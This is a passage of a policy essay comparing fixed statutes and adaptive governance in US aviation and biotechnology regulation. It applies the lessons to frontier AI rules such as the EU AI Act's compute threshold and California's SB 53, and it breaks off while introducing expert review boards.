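# Adaptive Governance and Fixed Statutes: What Aviation and Biotechnology Regulation Suggest for AI

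## Fixed statutes, adaptive governance and how they are combined

A fixed statute is a law whose requirements stay the same until the legislature amends it. Adaptive governance is regulation whose makers expect to revise it as knowledge and technology change. Governments usually regulate dangerous technologies with a mixture of the two. In US aviation, Congress has set a general duty of safety and left the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to decide how reliable an autopilot must be. The FAA relies on engineering committees and judges each aircraft design separately. Biotechnology regulation began with guidelines that a research funder could rewrite, and regulators later also applied statutes that Congress had written for other purposes.

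A hybrid regime combines a fixed statute with boards, standards or decisions that can change without new legislation. Regulators have used such regimes for aviation and biotechnology for decades. Lawmakers now have to decide whether one would work for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which developers replace within weeks or months.

### Two regulated fields and a new one

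US aviation law begins with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and writing air traffic rules. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved this work to a separate authority and added control of fares and routes. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and in 1958 Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which set up the agency now called the FAA. In 1967 the agency became part of the new Department of Transportation, which housed a new accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress made the NTSB independent in 1975. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress passed a law in 2020 that tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers.

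Biotechnology regulation has a shorter history and no founding statute. In early 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to debate the risks of recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA experiments, which laboratories had to follow as a condition of NIH funding. Congress considered bills in 1977 but passed none, and NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of 1978. As products neared the market, the White House published the Coordinated Framework of 1986, which divided responsibility for them among the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Agriculture under existing statutes. The Department of Agriculture wrote rules for engineered plants in 1987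 and replaced them in 2020, but a federal court struck down the replacement in December 2024.

A frontier AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google builds a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights. Thousands of specialised chips adjust those weights over weeks or months as the network processes large amounts of text, code and images. Staff then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and test it before release. The developer may release it as a chatbot, through a connection that other firms' software can use, or by publishing the weights, which lets anyone with the hardware run a copy. While the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can change it, its safeguards or the tools it may use without distributing anything. Reuel and Undheim (2024) point out in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive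 Governance* that some effects of such a model appear only in a particular use, while others affect every sector. They add that most of the expertise a regulator would need to judge the model is inside the industry, because few outsiders can afford the computing power.

### The case for leaving the law alone

For decades, the dominant view was that regulation should be "constant, simple and predictable", according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Anticipatory regulation* (2017). Such rules appeal to a firm about to spend years on a product. A definite rule is also easier to obey than a vague one. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) gives the example that most drivers would prefer a posted speed limit to a ban on driving unreasonably fast.

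A separate argument for fixed statutes is democratic consent. Voters can remove the legislators who passed a bad statute, but not the members of a standards committee. Dickinson argues that as formal rulemaking grows slower and riskier, agencies fall back on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which the public can see and influence less. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) wants technical bodies to have more authority over new technologies, including some say over what the rules cover, but openly acknowledges that this is a shift from democratic decision-making towards technocracy.

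Adaptive governance also invites lobbying, because each time a regulator reopens a rule, the firms that must obey it get another chance to weaken it or turn it against smaller rivals. Each large firm stands to gain more than any one member of the public stands to lose, so the firms take part and the public mostly doesn't. Reuel and Undheim list capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, among the dangers of the adaptive approach they recommend. But the risk of lobbying favors a fixed statute only if the statute was sound when it passed. Lobbyists also work on the original bill, and established firms often like the result. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told a London conference held by the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) that incumbents prefer existing rules because they succeeded under them,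 according to IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016).

Dickinson's case for stability covers only old, general law, such as negligence, contract and fraud, which courts extend case by case. He opposes new statutes aimed at a particular technology. His main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress wrote to stop hackers from breaking into government systems and in 1996 extended to practically any computer connected to the internet. Once office computers were common, the ban on exceeding "authorized access" could plausibly cover an employee who checked personal email at work. The Supreme Court did not narrow that reading until 2021, by six votes to three. The text had stayed the same while its meaning changed with the technology, so the fixed statute provided neither predictability nor a rule Congress had knowingly agreed to. The best candidate for a fixed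 statute is therefore a general one, which leaves someone else to fill in the detail.

### Why the law lags, and why waiting is no answer

Engineers can change a product in months, while legislatures and agencies commonly take years to change a rule. Scholars call the resulting lag the pacing problem. The European Union's AI Act is an example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and sorted AI systems into tiers by the risk of their uses. General-purpose models had no single use and fitted none of the tiers, so legislators had to add provisions for them during negotiations. Reuel and Undheim observe that legislators could do this only because the negotiations were still open. If the models had become popular after enactment, the Act might have largely failed to cover them.

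Dickinson draws the opposite lesson from the pacing problem, arguing that because specific rules go out of date, governments should not write them. The disagreement is about what general law can do without such rules. Courts apply negligence or fraud law after someone has suffered harm and sued. That is tolerable when a chatbot defames a person, but much less so for an airliner, where the rules are meant to ensure that defects are found before passengers board.

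Waiting to regulate is also risky because of the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society could control it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. Later the harm is plain, but by then firms, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist control. *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, a law review article, describes one way this happens. US agencies must meet a high standard of evidence before they may regulate, so they postpone regulation while they gather information. Meanwhile, the young industry consolidates and gains political allies, and by the time the agency can justify a rule, the industry can fight it.

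The dilemma is more severe in some fields than in others. Parson separates knowledge of a risk from the capacity to control it, and finds past successes where at least one of the two was strong. In civil aviation, knowledge comes slowly because serious failures are rare and have complex causes. Control is strong, however, because engineers can build in several layers of backup, a limited number of competent organisations run standardised designs, and nobody campaigns for less safe aircraft. Knowledge was even weaker in early recombinant DNA research, where experts disagreed about whether there was any serious danger, but public funders controlled the money and the researchers knew one another. Parson admits that the absence of a disaster there could be luck. He put artificial intelligence, as it stood in 2016, among the hard cases, where a loose label covers so many activities that a rule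 based on it would apply to the wrong ones or be easy to evade. Frontier models are a narrower target for regulation because few firms can afford to train one, but once a model's weights are published, its maker can no longer control it.

Adaptive governance comes from the management of fisheries, forests and other ecosystems, where managers had to act before they understood the system and learned from the results. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, two professors of technology governance, apply the idea to AI in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. They argue that regulators don't have to choose between acting blindly and waiting, because a legislature or agency can correct a rule once it knows more. They recall that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the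 boilers, which exploded. The first AI rules may well contain a similar mistake, so it is sensible to make them easy to correct.

The paper's opening example complicates its argument. In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act before the Act had fully come into force, and observers saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision. If officials can revise a rule in response to new evidence, they can also revise it under pressure, and it may be hard to tell from outside which has happened.

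### Four layers

A hybrid regime separates these problems by handling different matters at different levels. The same four layers recur in aviation and biotechnology regulation. In aviation, for example, all four address the risk that a critical system on an airliner will fail.

The top layer is the federal statute, which only Congress can change. It directs the FAA to set minimum safety standards for aircraft and to issue a type certificate, its approval of a design, when it finds that the design meets those standards.

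Agency regulation ranks below statute. It consists of binding rules that a government body makes under powers a statute gives it. The FAA's rules for large aeroplanes, for example, require that a system failure which would prevent safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable". To change those words, the agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and answer them.

The third layer is the technical standard or guidance document. FAA guidance defines "extremely improbable" as roughly one such failure in a billion flight hours and describes analyses a manufacturer can use to show that its design meets that standard. The guidance doesn't bind in the way the regulation does, since a manufacturer may propose another method. The agency can also reissue it through a less formal process.

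The decision on a single product comes last. An example is the type certificate the FAA issued for the original Boeing 737 in December 1967. The certificate applies a full set of rules to one design, and the FAA can later amend or suspend it without changing the rules for anyone else.

The layers are less distinct in biotechnology. The NIH guidelines of 1976 look like guidance, but they had much of the force of regulation because a laboratory that ignored them risked its funding. They were quick to change because they required little of the procedure that regulation does. But because they were enforced through funding, they did not bind companies that took no NIH money.

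### How often regulators plan to learn

Lower layers can change, but this does not show that anyone changes them for good reasons. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) looked for evidence that US agencies revisit old rules when knowledge improves. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all ordered reviews of existing regulations, but only the Bush review of 1992 left a public record of what the agencies did.

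The survey started from that record. A later summary for the American Bar Association, covering nearly 40 agencies, yielded eleven candidate initiatives. McCray and colleagues then asked administrative lawyers, agency staff and others for more and received twelve. Nine government-wide initiatives brought the total to 32. To pass the first screen, an initiative had to have actually happened and to concern the substance of rules rather than paperwork. More than half failed. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and nobody could confirm that they had been kept. There was also no evidence that the FAA had carried out a plan to have the public nominate the "worst three" of its rules.

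To count as planned adaptation, each remaining programme had to have committed in advance to re-examining its policy from scratch, and it had to make a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-examination. Some programmes changed rules without learning anything about their effects. Others studied their rules but did not revise them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, produced a series of studies of its past safety rules, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had led to a revision.

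The five programmes that passed were the EPA's air quality standards, aircraft safety, the FDA's monitoring of drugs after approval, and two sets of nutrition standards, one for people and one for animals. The air quality programme is the fullest example. The Clean Air Act requires a scientific review of each standard every five years, and Congress paid for research to inform the upcoming reviews of particulate matter. As evidence grew that the smallest particles did the most harm, the EPA moved its standard from visible smoke to particles under 10 micrometres and then to those under 2.5. But the agency missed its deadlines, and several reviews began only after lawsuits and court orders.

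Aircraft safety met the test without a review calendar. The advance commitment was the NTSB's standing capacity to investigate. The Board keeps teams ready for every civil aviation accident, studies near misses and maintains a database that can reveal patterns across crashes. Congress made the Board independent of the Department of Transportation after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners failed in flight and critics charged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted the Board's recommendations. FAA staff may help with an investigation but take no part in deciding the probable cause. By the time of the survey, the Board had issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible bodies had carried out over 80 per cent of them. Aircraft safety fits the test less closely than the air quality programme does, since the FAA may decline a recommendation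 and a flaw that has caused no incident may never be reviewed.

The officials whom McCray and colleagues interviewed had good reasons to be cautious about planned adaptation, which helps explain why only five programmes used it. It is hard to enforce a rule that may soon be gone, an agency that reverses itself looks weak, and money spent on old rules is not available for new ones. It is more surprising that outside groups, which fight new rules in court, then show little interest in reopening them. McCray and colleagues speculate that firms prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing, and that public-interest groups expect to be outspent if they have to fight over the same rule repeatedly. The second guess is the lobbying argument for fixed statutes, from the point of view of the groups that expect to lose. Where agencies did adopt planned adaptation, the push came from outside, often from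 Congress, and all five programmes separated the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule.

The search was informal and confined to the United States, so its result of five out of 32 does not show how common the practice is. The recombinant DNA guidelines were not among the candidates. The survey does show that agencies often leave a power to revise rules unused unless somebody outside the agency forces them to consider using it.

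### Adaptive regulation as the default

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a George Washington University paper of September 2026, goes further and recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies. It bases this recommendation on four features that such technologies often share: information is scarce at the start; the technology keeps changing in successive rounds; it may carry a small chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad; and people react to the regulation itself by evading it or turning against it.

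The first two features are mainly what make adaptation the default. A rule written early rests on thin evidence about a product that will soon change, so its errors tend to grow over time. Periodic review gives the regulator a chance to catch them. How firm that review should be is debatable. *Evidence-First Regulation*, another paper from the same university, proposes a learning plan with scheduled review points that do not bind the agency. The EPA's record gives reason to doubt that this would be enough, since judges had to enforce even a binding five-year duty. A sunset clause, under which a rule lapses on a set date unless somebody renews it, makes neglect harder, but it also lets opponents end the rule just by blocking renewal.

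Reactions to a rule call for other tools. The George Washington paper recommends trying to prevent risks and also planning how to cope with those that prevention misses. At the IRGC conference, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University suggested using "red teams" to find ways of gaming a rule before it takes effect, while it is still easy to change.

Learning from experience works least well for extreme outcomes. The NTSB can improve aviation one accident at a time because the industry, the regulator and the public can still act on the findings after even a terrible crash. Where the first serious failure could itself be the catastrophe, a review afterwards comes too late. The paper therefore treats such cases separately and says regulators should specify the extreme outcome in advance and work through scenarios that could lead to it.

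## What the statute fixes and what it leaves to regulators

A statute for a dangerous technology has a goal, such as safe flight, and a definition of what it covers, such as aircraft. The definition tends to go out of date sooner than the goal. Passengers wanted safe flight in 1938 and want it now, and an agency can keep working out what safety requires as aircraft change. But a definition usually describes the technology as it was when legislators wrote the law. When engineers later find another way to make the same product, the definition may cover things nobody worries about or miss things people do worry about.

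### Safe flight as an open goal

The FAA's main safety powers come from section 44701 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, *General requirements*. It requires the FAA Administrator to promote safe flight by setting minimum standards for the design, construction and performance of aircraft. Further clauses cover inspection, fuel reserves and crew hours, and the last extends the power to "practices, methods, and procedures the Administrator finds necessary for safety in air commerce".

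Congress used much the same wording in 1938, when airliners had piston engines, and kept it in the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, two months before Pan American began flying the Boeing 707 jet across the Atlantic. The FAA needed no new mandate to set standards for jets, or later for aircraft with computerized flight controls. More recently, the design of Boeing's 787 allowed connections between the passengers' network and the systems that control the aircraft, a hazard that the FAA's existing rules did not address. In 2008, before the 787 had carried any passengers, the agency issued special conditions, which are extra requirements for a single design. Boeing had to show that nobody in the cabin could interfere with the flight systems. Congress did not add the word "cybersecurity" to section 44701 until 2024.

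The definition of an aircraft is almost as open as the goal. Another section of the same title defines an aircraft as any contrivance invented, used or designed to fly in the air. After Raphael Pirker flew a small foam drone around the University of Virginia in 2011, the FAA fined him $10,000 for flying recklessly. A judge threw out the fine, ruling that the drone was a model aircraft. In 2014 the NTSB, which hears appeals against FAA penalties, reversed the judge and held that a drone is an aircraft. A definition that Congress had written for airliners therefore gave the FAA authority over a product that hobbyists could buy in a shop.

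Congress was less successful when it legislated in detail. In 2012 it barred the FAA from making any new rule about model aircraft, which at the time were mostly flown by club members at weekends. Cheap camera drones then sold in very large numbers, and the exception covered many of their owners because they were hobbyists. When the FAA required all owners of small drones to register, a hobbyist named John Taylor sued, and in 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the requirement for model aircraft because the 2012 law plainly forbade it. Congress restored registration later that year. It had to step in five years after passing the narrow exception, while the general mandate around that exception was nearly eighty years old.

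Congress still legislates for particular kinds of aircraft. The notes to *49 USC 40101* list provisions on drones, supersonic aircraft and advanced air mobility (mostly electric air taxis). These provisions supplement the general mandate, so a gap in one of them rarely leaves an aircraft outside the FAA's authority.

An open goal also has limits. A drone that films a neighbour's garden invades privacy without endangering anyone, and the FAA left privacy out of its 2016 drone rules because it regarded privacy as outside its mission. A broad power does not guarantee that the agency will use it well either, since Section 44701 was fully in force when the FAA approved the 737 MAX.

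Aviation also had an advantage that other fields may lack, because the activity that defines it creates the hazard. Anything that flies can fall on somebody or hit something else in the air, so a definition based on flying would need revision only if engineers found a way to fly without that risk. Biotechnology regulators had no such property to build on, and their definitions have caused much more trouble.

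### Old statutes for new organisms

In the Coordinated Framework of 1986, the White House science office judged that the United States did not need a statute for biotechnology. It reasoned that the risk of an engineered organism depends on what it is and how people use it, and that federal agencies already had laws for most of the likely products. The FDA would regulate engineered foods and drugs as it did other foods and drugs. The EPA would handle pesticides under the pesticide statute and review many engineered microbes under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which meant reading "chemical substance" to include living things. The Department of Agriculture would regulate plants under laws that Congress had passed to keep out pests and diseases.

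The policy avoided a fight in Congress, where the bills of 1977 had already failed, and gave companies regulators they knew. But each agency inherited goals and definitions that Congress had chosen for other problems. The clearest case is the Agriculture Department's 1987 rules. Because its statutes concerned plant pests, the department claimed authority over an engineered plant when the organism that supplied, received or carried the DNA was a plant pest, or when the department had reason to suspect that the engineered plant was one.

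For the first engineered crops this worked well enough. Developers commonly moved genes into a plant with *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours on plants and is therefore a plant pest. Nearly every crop made that way fell under the rules, though the tumours had little to do with any risk the finished crop might pose. Developers later learned to shoot DNA into cells on metal particles, and then to edit a plant's own genes. In 2016 the department told a scientist at Pennsylvania State University that his mushroom, edited to brown more slowly, did not need its review because he had used no plant pest. Nobody had shown that edited mushrooms were safer than crops made with *Agrobacterium*.

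The department knew that its definition was failing. Its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) issued a replacement in May 2020, after nearly 15 years of rulemaking proposals, according to The Daily Intake, a blog on food law. The National Law Review describes the new rule as a response to advances in genetic engineering and to what APHIS had learned about plant pest risk. The agency would now look mainly at a plant's new properties, and it exempted plants whose changes conventional breeding could also have produced. At least 99 engineered plants had received exemptions by the end of 2024, according to ISAAA's *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024).

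In 2021 a group of farming, food-safety and environmental organisations sued, arguing that APHIS had in effect given up federal oversight of these plants. On 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato, of the federal district court for Northern California, agreed in part. He found that the agency had acted arbitrarily and capriciously, as Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024) reports. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules, this means in practice that the agency failed to give adequate reasons for its choice. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, highlights two "significant errors" by APHIS that the ruling identified. The agency had exempted changes that conventional breeding could achieve, and it had left out its authority over noxious weeds, which Congress had given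 the department in 2000 alongside its authority over plant pests.

The second error concerned the agency's decision to use less power than the statute gave it, which the judge wanted properly explained. This differs from the usual picture of a court restraining an agency that has taken too much power. An open mandate lets a regulator narrow its use of power as well as expand it, and a court may examine either decision equally closely.

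The judge set the rule aside immediately. APHIS announced that exemptions and permits it had already issued would stay valid, but it could not say whether the same was true of a 13 November notice that had lengthened the list of changes an exempt plant may contain. The 2020 rule had a working mechanism for keeping its definition current, and APHIS had used it less than three weeks before the ruling. On 19 December the agency returned to its earlier approach, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA reverts to pre-2020 regulatory framework for genetically engineered organisms*. A plant's legal status again depended on whether its developer had used a plant pest, after 15 years of rulemaking and four and a half years under the new rule.

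### The European definition by method

The European Union did write a statute for engineered organisms, and defined them by how they are made. Directive 2001/18, from March 2001, treats an organism as genetically modified if someone has altered its genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or recombination. It exempts mutagenesis, in which breeders cause mutations. Breeders had been exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants since the middle of the twentieth century, and legislators saw no reason to put decades of ordinary crops through a new approval process.

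Gene editing also causes mutations, though at a site the breeder chooses. A French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, and other groups went to court over whether the exemption covered it. On 25 July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover techniques that had appeared, or had mostly developed, since the directive's adoption. The argument for this was sound, since legislators had justified the exemption by the older techniques' long safety record, which the new ones lacked. Oddly, though, a breeder who bombards thousands of seeds and finds one with a useful mutation has an exempt plant, while a breeder who makes the same mutation with an editing tool must put the plant through the full authorisation procedure, even though editing is likely to cause fewer random changes.

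The rule was also hard to enforce. Laboratories cannot tell whether the same DNA sequence came from nature, conventional breeding or editing, as the EU's network of testing laboratories stressed in 2023. An inspector with a sample of imported grain might therefore be unable to tell whether the law applied to it. A law that defines products by how they were made can be enforced only if the method leaves a trace in the product, as inserting a gene from an unrelated species usually does.

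Repairing the definition took the EU most of a decade. Member states asked the European Commission for a study in November 2019, and in April 2021 the Commission reported that the law was no longer fit for plants made with some of the new techniques. It proposed a new regulation in July 2023. Parliament approved the member states' version without amendments on 17 June 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) records. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, almost exactly ten years after the court's ruling. The European Commission confirms that the old rules govern gene-edited plants until then.

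The new law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), keeps the 2001 definition but exempts one group of edited plants, category 1, from the rules for genetically modified organisms. A plant belongs to this group if its changes are of a kind and number that nature or conventional breeding could produce. For targeted edits, each inserted or substituted stretch may be at most 20 nucleotides (letters of the DNA sequence) long, while deletions may be of any length. No more than three such edits may fall within the part of the DNA that codes for a single protein. The whole plant may have up to 20 changes per basic set of chromosomes, so the limit is 120 for bread wheat, which has six sets. All other edited plants are category 2 and still need authorisation.

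Legislators chose these numbers as evidence that a plant resembles what breeders already produce, and they concluded from long experience with such plants that the risk is acceptable. The numbers do not measure danger. A single deletion could in principle make a plant more toxic, while a barley plant could have forty harmless edits and still be just inside the limit. The regulation's preamble describes the check for category 1 as technical and says that it involves no risk assessment. Inf'OGM, a French news site critical of genetically modified crops, regards the result as, in effect, the deregulation of most of the new plants.

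Because the limits depend on what scientists know about natural mutation, the regulation lets the Commission change them by delegated act, the EU's term for a measure by which the Commission amends or supplements a law without a new legislative procedure. The Commission must first publish a report, with a review of the scientific literature, showing that the present criteria no longer match what nature and breeding can produce. It must also show that plants within the new limits would still carry a similar potential risk to conventional ones. Parliament or the member states then have two months to block the change, and either can extend this to four. They can also revoke the power at any time, and it renews every five years unless one of them objects.

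Only legislators can change the separate list of traits that exclude a plant from category 1, which are tolerance to herbicides and production of a known insecticidal substance. This division makes sense because how many mutations occur in nature is a factual question on which scientific opinion may change, while the policy on herbicide-tolerant crops involves a dispute about farming that voters might expect politicians to settle. Even the Commission's power over the limits was contentious, however. A Council of the EU document shows that several member states asked for legal advice on how far it should go.

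Nobody has used the power yet, and there has been little occasion to. In September 2026 the Commission was still collecting comments on the measures that will specify what information breeders must submit. The regulation covers only plants. Gene-edited animals, fungi and microbes remain under the 2001 directive because legislators thought scientists knew less about them.

### Computation as the boundary for AI

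The problem was harder for lawmakers who wanted to cover frontier AI. They were worried about what a model can do, but a model's abilities are difficult to measure, and developers find some of them only after release. The amount of computation used in training is easier to establish. Developers can estimate it before training starts with a common approximation, which multiplies the planned number of adjustable weights by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model learns from, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Austria's telecoms regulator has the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

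Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk, and so faces stricter rules, if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act elsewhere explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, though its developer may argue that it is an exception. The European Commission can also decide to put a model below this threshold in the same class, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

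The legal definition of high impact capabilities refers to "the most advanced models", which change every few months, so it keeps pace with the industry without amendment. The 10^25 threshold, however, stays where legislators set it in 2023. Llama 3 405B had already exceeded it almost fourfold when Meta published the weights in July 2024, about a week before the Act entered into force. As training runs grow, the presumption covers more and more models that are far from the frontier, and their developers must either take on duties meant for the leading developers or argue that those duties should not apply to them.

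The drafters foresaw this, and Article 51 says that the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, as the technology changes. But by spring 2026 the Commission had not used this power. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and several governments had asked for one and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. The rules were due to become enforceable in August 2026.

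The Commission has defensible reasons to hesitate before raising the threshold. A company that began a large training run in 2025 planned around the existing figure, and a higher one would release some models from supervision just as the Commission gained its enforcement power. Bertuzzi presents the case as an early test of whether the Act can adapt while remaining predictable. Still, the Commission is able to delay, as American environmental regulators have done by missing deadlines. Its duty to act has no deadline, so it is hard to show that the Commission has failed in it.

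Changing the threshold would solve only part of the problem. Digital Magazin points out that an efficient model can have more dangerous capabilities than a wasteful one just above the threshold, despite using less computation. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, to pass on much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. A model may also perform far better when it has more time to reason about each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. Computation is a proxy for capability, roughly as *Agrobacterium* was for the risks of a new crop. The two were linked when regulators chose the test, but developers have strong commercial reasons to find cheaper methods, and each new method weakens the link.

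Another part of the definition concerns release. Product laws usually apply once a company puts something on the market, but an AI developer may get much of a model's value by using it internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may cover models that never reach the public, and that companies should not assume otherwise. The question is unsettled, but if she is right, the Act avoids a gap in coverage that could otherwise grow as developers keep their strongest systems to themselves.

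California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, sets its computing threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with the same computing threshold, but its second test was whether training had cost more than $100 million. The version that passed in June 2025 also covered some distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing to changes that brought it much closer to California's law, including adoption of the revenue test.

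*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, traces the figure of 10^26 to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report, and to update the definition as needed. The figure applied only until the department issued its definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The states then put the temporary figure into statute, where an official can no longer change it.

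California at least requires regular review of its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the terms "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology and recommend changes to the legislature, but it cannot make those changes itself. New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and report annually, which gives the state a regular occasion to discuss its own definitions. Neither state has completed a full round of review, so there is no evidence yet on whether its legislature will respond.

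CSIS concludes that the EU's regime covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current state law. It finds their demands on developers more alike. Both chiefly require developers to write a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, and publish how they do so. In aviation, Section 44701 gives the FAA an open goal and leaves it nearly all the detail. SB 53 is precise about who must comply, but it has no equivalent of the FAA's duty to prescribe minimum safety standards. Its central requirement is that large developers publish and follow a framework they write themselves. If the definition fails, California has no broader mandate to fall back on, whereas the FAA had one when the first drones appeared. The AI Act is somewhere in between, since it obliges developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice.

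### How much Congress can leave open

A federal AI statute on the aviation model would give an agency a goal and let it work out the rest. The US Constitution assigns legislative power to Congress, but the Supreme Court has long held that Congress may delegate decisions to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The test is lenient, and the Court applied it again in June 2025, when it upheld by six votes to three the Federal Communications Commission's power to set the levy that pays for telephone and internet service in poor and remote areas. "Safety in air commerce" has never been at serious risk of failing this test, and a comparable phrase about AI would probably survive too.

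An agency faces more trouble when it relies on ambiguous wording. From 1984, a precedent called *Chevron* required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Herring fishermen had objected to paying for the federal observers they had to carry on their boats, a payment the fisheries statute did not clearly require. The court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still give weight to an agency's experience.

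*Loper Bright* leaves room for open mandates. The court recognised that Congress may expressly give an agency the power to define a term, fill in details or decide what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then determines the limits of the grant and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. A clause about what the Administrator "finds necessary" reads like such a grant. A statute that required an agency to set a computation threshold, and to revise it by regulation when the technology changed, would be an even clearer grant.

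The Coordinated Framework's approach would fare much worse. In 1986 the agencies read statutes about chemicals and plant pests to cover living products that Congress had not had in mind. An agency that tried this with AI today would have to persuade a court that its reading was the best one. It would also face the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. Under that doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, and an old or obscure clause is not usually enough. Biden's reporting duty for AI developers rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute about industrial supplies. Trump revoked the order imposing the duty before any court had to decide whether the statute authorised it.

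These doctrines bind federal agencies. California and New York delegate authority under their own constitutions, and *Loper Bright* did not prevent either state from letting an official adjust the threshold.

Congress also has less choice than before over who exercises a delegated power. Since 1935 the Supreme Court had allowed it to create commissions whose members the president could remove only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. In May 2025 the court let President Trump keep two officials he had dismissed from such bodies out of office while their cases continued, but indicated that the Federal Reserve was a special case. In September 2026 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) wrote in *The AI Regulatory Commission* that independent agencies had landed on the "constitutional garbage heap", and that the court had spared only the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others.

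Sunstein wants a five-member AI commission anyway, with authority to make rules and explicit power to issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. He would prefer it to be independent but thinks Congress probably cannot make it so. As a substitute, he suggests that the president publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, though he concedes that nobody could enforce the promise.

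The loss of independence makes a broad mandate riskier. The FAA has always worked under presidential control, but there is little political demand for less safe aircraft, and successive administrations have interpreted section 44701 in roughly the same way. Federal AI policy, by contrast, changed sharply between 2023 and 2025. An agency with an open mandate over frontier models could tighten its rules under one president and abandon them under another without any change to the statute, subject only to the kind of judicial review that overturned the Agriculture Department's rule. Congress could limit these shifts by writing a minimum requirement into the statute, such as a duty to test the most capable models before release, while letting the agency decide which models those are and how to test them.

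## Expert review boards

An agency that must decide which AI models to test, and how, needs people who understand the models. Regulators had the same need for expertise when biology was changing quickly, and they turned to expert review boards. These are standing panels of specialists that advise on or decide individual cases and propose changes to the rules. The best-known American example, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, belonged to NIH and had no statute of its own. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) issues licences under an Act of Parliament that sets some limits the authority cannot change.

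### Scientists write the first rules

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. These experiments would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours. Most recombinant DNA work used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might colonise people. They also asked NIH to set up a committee on the risks, which it did that October. Nobody could enforce the pause, but researchers largely observed it.

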